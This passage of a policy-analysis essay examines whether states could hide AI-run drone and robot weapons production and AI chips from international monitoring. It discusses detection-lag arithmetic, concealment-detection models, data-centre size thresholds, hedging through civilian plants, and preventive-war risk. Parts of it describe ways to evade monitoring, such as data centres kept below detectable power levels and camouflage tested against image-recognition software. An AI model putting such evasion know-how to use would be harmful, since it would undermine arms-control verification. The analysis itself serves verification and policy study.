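| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 16.8 million |

The German air force of the 1930s doubled about every 18 months, so it would have grown by some 60 per cent during a one-year lag. Britain could survive an error of that size because Germany still had to train pilots and mechanics, and because British factories built more aircraft than German ones in 1940. If German output had doubled every six months, it would have quadrupled during the same lag.

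A late start is also harder to make up when growth is exponential. If the observer responds by expanding as fast as the builder, and both double every six months, a builder with a year's head start keeps four times the observer's production capacity. The ratio shrinks only if the observer grows faster or a shortage slows the builder.

The builder's stock grows more slowly at first. A builder that starts at 100,000 drones a year and doubles its output every six months makes about 216,000 in the first year, roughly twice what it would have made without a surge. An observer who takes a year to recognise the build-up is late, but still recognises it before most of the drones are built.

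The last column mainly shows where the rule stops holding. If production started at 100,000 drones a year and doubled every month, after two years it would reach 1.7 trillion a year, or about 200 for every person on Earth. German fighter production in 1944, one of the fastest real cases, doubled in about four and a half months.

The rule also assumes that output starts rising on the first day. A builder that needs new plants will spend most of the first year constructing them. If construction takes eight months and output then doubles every six, output grows by a factor of 1.6 during a 12-month lag, rather than 4. An observer who recognises the construction within those eight months can see the first new plant open. But this delay doesn't apply to a builder that adds night shifts at existing plants or makes drones in rented workshops.

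The lag also isn't fixed, because a larger build-up leaves more traces. Suppose the observer notices the build-up once output reaches eight times its starting level, then needs another three months to be sure. By then, a builder that doubles its output every year will have reached 9.5 times its starting level, and one that doubles every six months will have reached 11.3 times. Under this assumption, the builder's speed matters much less than it would with a fixed lag, until the doubling time is about as short as the observer's three months.

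### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog more formally model the race between concealment and detection in secret nuclear weapons programmes. They chose most of the inputs for their plausibility because little can be measured.

Their index is $P - D$, where $P$ is a state's ability to hide a programme and $D$ is the rest of the world's ability to find it. They set $P$ at 20 and $D$ at 50 in 2025, so the index starts at −30, a clear lead for the observers. These values have no physical unit.

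The ability to hide grows smoothly, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons:

$$P(t) = \frac{120}{1 + 5e^{-gt}}$$

Here $t$ is time in years and $g$ sets the speed. The curve rises quickly at first and levels off towards 120. Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to adopt new tools only after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

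The model then converts the index into the chance of detecting a secret programme:

$$\Pr(\text{detection}) = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{0.4(P-D)}}$$

The observers detect 89 per cent of programmes when they are five points ahead, 55 per cent when the two sides are level, and 21 per cent when they are five points behind.

Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average and count how many would go undetected in a decade. They also test a "moonshot" scenario, in which detection improves by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and responds more sharply to the index.

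| Progress in hiding | Nominal doubling time | Hiding overtakes detection | Undetected attempts in 10 years | With the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A much simpler calculation that leaves out the moonshot gives almost the same results. Multiplying the number of years in which hiding is ahead of detection by 0.05 attempts a year and by the 90 per cent chance of escaping detection gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when hiding overtakes detection, which follows from the growth curves that Allison and Herzog assumed.

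With those curves, hiding must also come out ahead eventually, because $P$ can approach 120 while $D$ stops at 59, or at 82 with the moonshot. Even in the case most favourable to observers, hiding moves ahead after 10.3 years under the formula, about four months after the simulation ends.

In another version, more states try to build a bomb when hiding is far ahead of detection. The fastest case then has 1.44 undetected attempts in a decade, or 0.90 with the moonshot. The article's claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest cases looks wrong, because the equation gives a cut of only about 6 per cent.

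A more useful result for factories is that, when the ability to hide grows quickly, introducing a better detector two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as good. The rule for detection lags leads to much the same conclusion.

The rest of the model applies less well to a robot build-up. A bomb programme needs only a small amount of material, and in the model a programme does not become easier to find as it grows. A robot build-up would leave more traces as output rose. The model also treats detection as yes or no, but an observer might know that robot factories exist without knowing how many robots they make.

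### How much computing power could be hidden

AI-run factories would need computer chips, and researchers who design agreements to limit AI have tried to estimate how many chips a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Public evidence links 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for.

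They also ask how small a data centre has to be before it blends in. They measure size by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would give the same computing power:

- At 10,000 H100s, a data centre draws about 10 megawatts. It needs large cooling equipment that looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres.
- At 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

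In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The 10-megawatt detection threshold rests on this single analysis. If a state actively tried to conceal its data centres, hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips could not be ruled out.

On Binder's assumptions, about 900 servers could run 20 humanoid plants. They would draw about 11 megawatts, close to the limit of what the program could find. Even if the builder needed far more servers, it might not have to hide them, because it could rent space in a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier study that puts the number of such centres at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide.

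*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, considers the same problem for a possible agreement between the United States and China. It describes Plan A, which is what the forecasters think governments should do. Under this plan, the two countries would trace existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips.

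The scenario's supplement on secret projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80 per cent confidence interval and assumes that both governments carry out their plans competently. That share of today's 20.2 million chips would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000, though the world will probably have many more by the time of any such agreement.

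This is much less than the 5 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for, mainly because they rely on public evidence, while Plan A assumes that governments can use the chip makers' sales records and send inspectors. A country facing an uncooperative rival might be closer to relying on public evidence.

Total computing power seems easier to estimate than its location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed over 500 AI supercomputers but estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Yet two estimates of China's total computing power nearly matched. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip the country had obtained. A companion article estimated the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and put it at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. The two writers did not share their numbers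 until both had finished, though the second warned that they could both be wrong by the same amount.

Careless comparisons can produce much larger discrepancies. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an official Chinese total of 1,882 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second) with China's share of the Top500 supercomputer list. The list covers only machines whose owners submit results, and it measures their speed at high-precision arithmetic, while totals for AI usually count faster, less precise calculations. Most of the gap may therefore come from differences in what the two figures measure.

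Large diversions of chips are discovered, but often late. Epoch AI estimates smuggling into China partly from criminal cases, including one in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be about 60,000 to 80,000 chips.

Better software could also reduce the number of chips a builder needs to hide. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that if both governments learned of a far more efficient way to build powerful AI, each could use it without the other knowing.

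### Is a robot army too big to hide?

Robots that build more robots need mines, power stations and machine tools. A state trying to outgrow every rival would have to expand all of them, and satellite analysts and trade partners would notice.

But the first few million weapons would need far less industry. A million humanoids weighing 60 kilograms each would weigh 60,000 tonnes. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, so it produces that weight in roughly half an hour. A square kilometre of factory buildings might need about the same amount of steel. Ten million small drones at 1.5 kilograms each would weigh only 15,000 tonnes.

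A million humanoids would weigh more than 1 per cent as much as the annual steel output of a country that makes five million tonnes a year. A billion would weigh 6 per cent as much as China's annual steel output. Size is therefore a good reason to expect observers to notice a build-up that is very large or takes place in a small country, but a poor reason to expect them to notice the first few million drones in a country that already has a huge industry.

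Machine-tool orders might rise early in a build-up, but that would not indicate weapons production, since every country with capable robots would probably be expanding its factories.

### Fewer witnesses, more sites

Automation helps the builder by reducing the number of people who know what a plant makes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller data centres employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces, and the same should hold for small automated factories. AI could also help the builder run hundreds of small sites, which German aircraft managers found too difficult in 1944.

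However, spreading production across many sites makes the programme's existence easier to discover, because each site gives the observer another chance to find something. It also makes the programme's size harder to judge. Suppose there are 100 small plants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery in a given year. The observer is then more than 99 per cent likely to find at least one that year, but will find only five on average.

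An observer with two independent ways of searching can estimate how many plants it has missed. If one search finds $n_1$ sites, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ sites appear on both lists, then the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For example, if satellite analysts find 12 sites, informants name 10, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The observer has located 19 sites and is missing about half. But if the largest plants are the easiest to find by both methods, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

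Automation also creates new evidence to steal. AI managers can't be bribed, but they have to exchange data with the machines they run and will probably keep detailed production records. An intruder who got into the central system could learn the output of all 100 plants, which few factory workers could report. Koopmanschap and Barten list cyber and signals intelligence among the ways to find hidden chips, but do not estimate how well these methods would work. A builder could keep its factory networks separate, though it would then lose some of the advantage of managing them together.

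### What AI can do for analysts

Observers can use AI too. Allison and Herzog report that the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes by combining vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive traces. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illegal purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. A similar system could look for drone production by combining records of machine-tool sales and motor deliveries with images of new factory halls, none of which would prove much alone.

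AI would shorten some parts of a detection lag more than others. Suppose a 12-month lag consists of three months before the builder leaves any visible sign, six more before an analyst looks at the right evidence, and another three before officials believe the result. If AI cuts the middle stage to two weeks, the total falls to six and a half months. For a builder that doubles its output every six months, growth before recognition drops from fourfold to about twofold. That is a large gain, but AI analysis does little to shorten the other six months. Hitler, for example, cut short the officer who gave him a good estimate of Soviet tank production, and a more accurate estimate would probably not have helped.

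Better sensors could shorten the first stage. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a hypothetical case in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. If that pace lasted until 2040, the decade would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The example concerns submarines. Satellite sensors might also improve faster, but better cameras would still show only the roof of a factory.

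The builder can respond by using AI to test its own camouflage. It could run pictures of a disguised plant through commercial image-recognition software and change the disguise until the software no longer detected the plant. Allison and Herzog note that deliberate concealment already makes automatic detection of nuclear sites difficult, even with thermal images.

Institutions may be a bigger obstacle for the observer than technology. According to Allison and Herzog, promising detection software can sit unused for years because of testing rules, commercial secrecy and concerns about sovereignty. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation. The builder of an AI-run industry would already be using good AI every day, so an observer that waited for a crisis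 before adopting its own would start well behind.

### Civilian plants that could switch to weapons

A builder might not need to hide its factories. It could make civilian robots and drones openly, then switch to weapons when it wanted them. Allison and Herzog describe a nuclear version of this strategy, "hedging", in which a state develops the necessary technology for civilian use and puts off deciding whether to build a bomb. It differs from "hiding", or building weapons in secret, and from "sprinting", or building them openly as fast as possible.

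Hedging could produce a faster surge than any construction programme. Suppose a country makes ten million civilian drones and 500,000 military ones a year, then converts half of its civilian production to military drones. Military output rises 11-fold to 5.5 million a year, while total drone output stays the same. Reaching that level through growth alone, with military output doubling every six months, would take nearly 21 months. The lag rule is little help here, because the build-up was visible for years and the observer has to detect a change of use.

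The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the difficulty of controlling a dual-use technology depends on its distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and its integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. War on the Rocks illustrates the theory with two extremes. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is comparatively easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets.

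If military and civilian uses look alike, observers need closer inspections, but if the technology is also in use everywhere, those inspections risk exposing other military and commercial secrets. The observer then needs the kind of access that the builder has most reason to refuse. The theory doesn't explain everything, and War on the Rocks points out that ordinary political disputes also helped to prevent an inspection system for biological weapons.

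A civilian drone plant is hard to classify, much more like the fermenter than the silo, and inspectors could learn a lot about the builder's electronics and factory software. Humanoids might be even harder to classify, because the same robot could load trucks or assemble munitions, and changing its task might only require new software. A builder could therefore keep its robots in civilian work and move them into weapons plants when needed.

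Conversion would still leave some signs. Attack drones need explosives, detonators and radios that resist jamming, and soldiers need to practise with the drones. Making five million drones a year, each carrying one kilogram of explosive, would take 5,000 tonnes of explosive a year. Mining companies use far more than that, but mostly ammonium nitrate mixtures that are poorly suited to small warheads. An observer might therefore learn more by watching explosives plants than drone factories.

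A builder could weaken this check by stockpiling warheads slowly over several years. It would then only need to attach them to civilian drones, and could do much of that work in ordinary warehouses. But a large stock of warheads with few declared weapons to carry them would be suspicious if an observer found it.

### Why hidden arming could cause a war

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model what happens when a state can shift the balance of power by investing in its armed forces. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the state knows the rival would attack before the new weapons were ready and so doesn't build them. If the state can invest unseen, it may try to finish the build-up before the rival notices. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a build-up is under way.

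In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is secretly converting its drone plants, and has a 60 per cent chance of finding evidence if so. The observer searches and finds nothing, which lowers the probability of a secret conversion only to about 15 per cent. An observer willing to attack at any probability above 10 per cent would still attack, and about 85 per cent of such attacks would hit a country that was not converting anything. If the observer had had a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence, an empty search would have lowered the probability to about 4 per cent, and it would not have attacked.

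Good detection protects a peaceful builder as well as the observer. A country with a large civilian robot industry might accept some inspections to avoid the kind of suspicion Iraq faced in 2002. Automation would make such suspicion harder to dispel if it removed evidence that the country had not switched to making weapons.

The threat of attack also has to be credible. Few states would bomb the factories of a nuclear-armed power, so it might convert them openly.

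Economic growth alone can also shift power, and Debs and Monteiro contrast such shifts with military investment. A civilian robot industry would produce both, since its factories would grow in plain view and could later be converted to make weapons. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of one country growing by 150 per cent a year and another by 100 per cent. If they started equal, the faster one would be about nine times larger after ten years. That might frighten the slower country even if it could watch every factory.

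*Hedging for Better Bets* models a response short of war, in which the declining state limits the rising state's power. The rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of its intentions. In the model, that evidence is enough to avert preventive war even when power shifts a lot, unless the declining state already knows that the two states' goals conflict.

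For robot factories, limited containment might mean restricting sales of machine tools and precision gearboxes while expanding one's own drone production. But the rising state would still have to show peaceful intentions by doing something that a state planning an attack would not. Making civilian robots wouldn't show this, because either kind of state would do it for the money. Letting inspectors count the drones leaving a plant, or accepting a low limit on warheads, would be better evidence.

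Plan A proposes a stronger version of this. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries would allow AI-driven economic growth only in special zones that all the parties monitored. Observers would have a limited number of places to watch, and a large automated factory anywhere else would be suspicious whatever it made. The rule would make it easier to detect a hidden robot industry than a civilian one inside the zones that was preparing to switch to weapons. To detect that switch, inspectors would have to track the robots and drones after they left the factory, or at least track the explosives.
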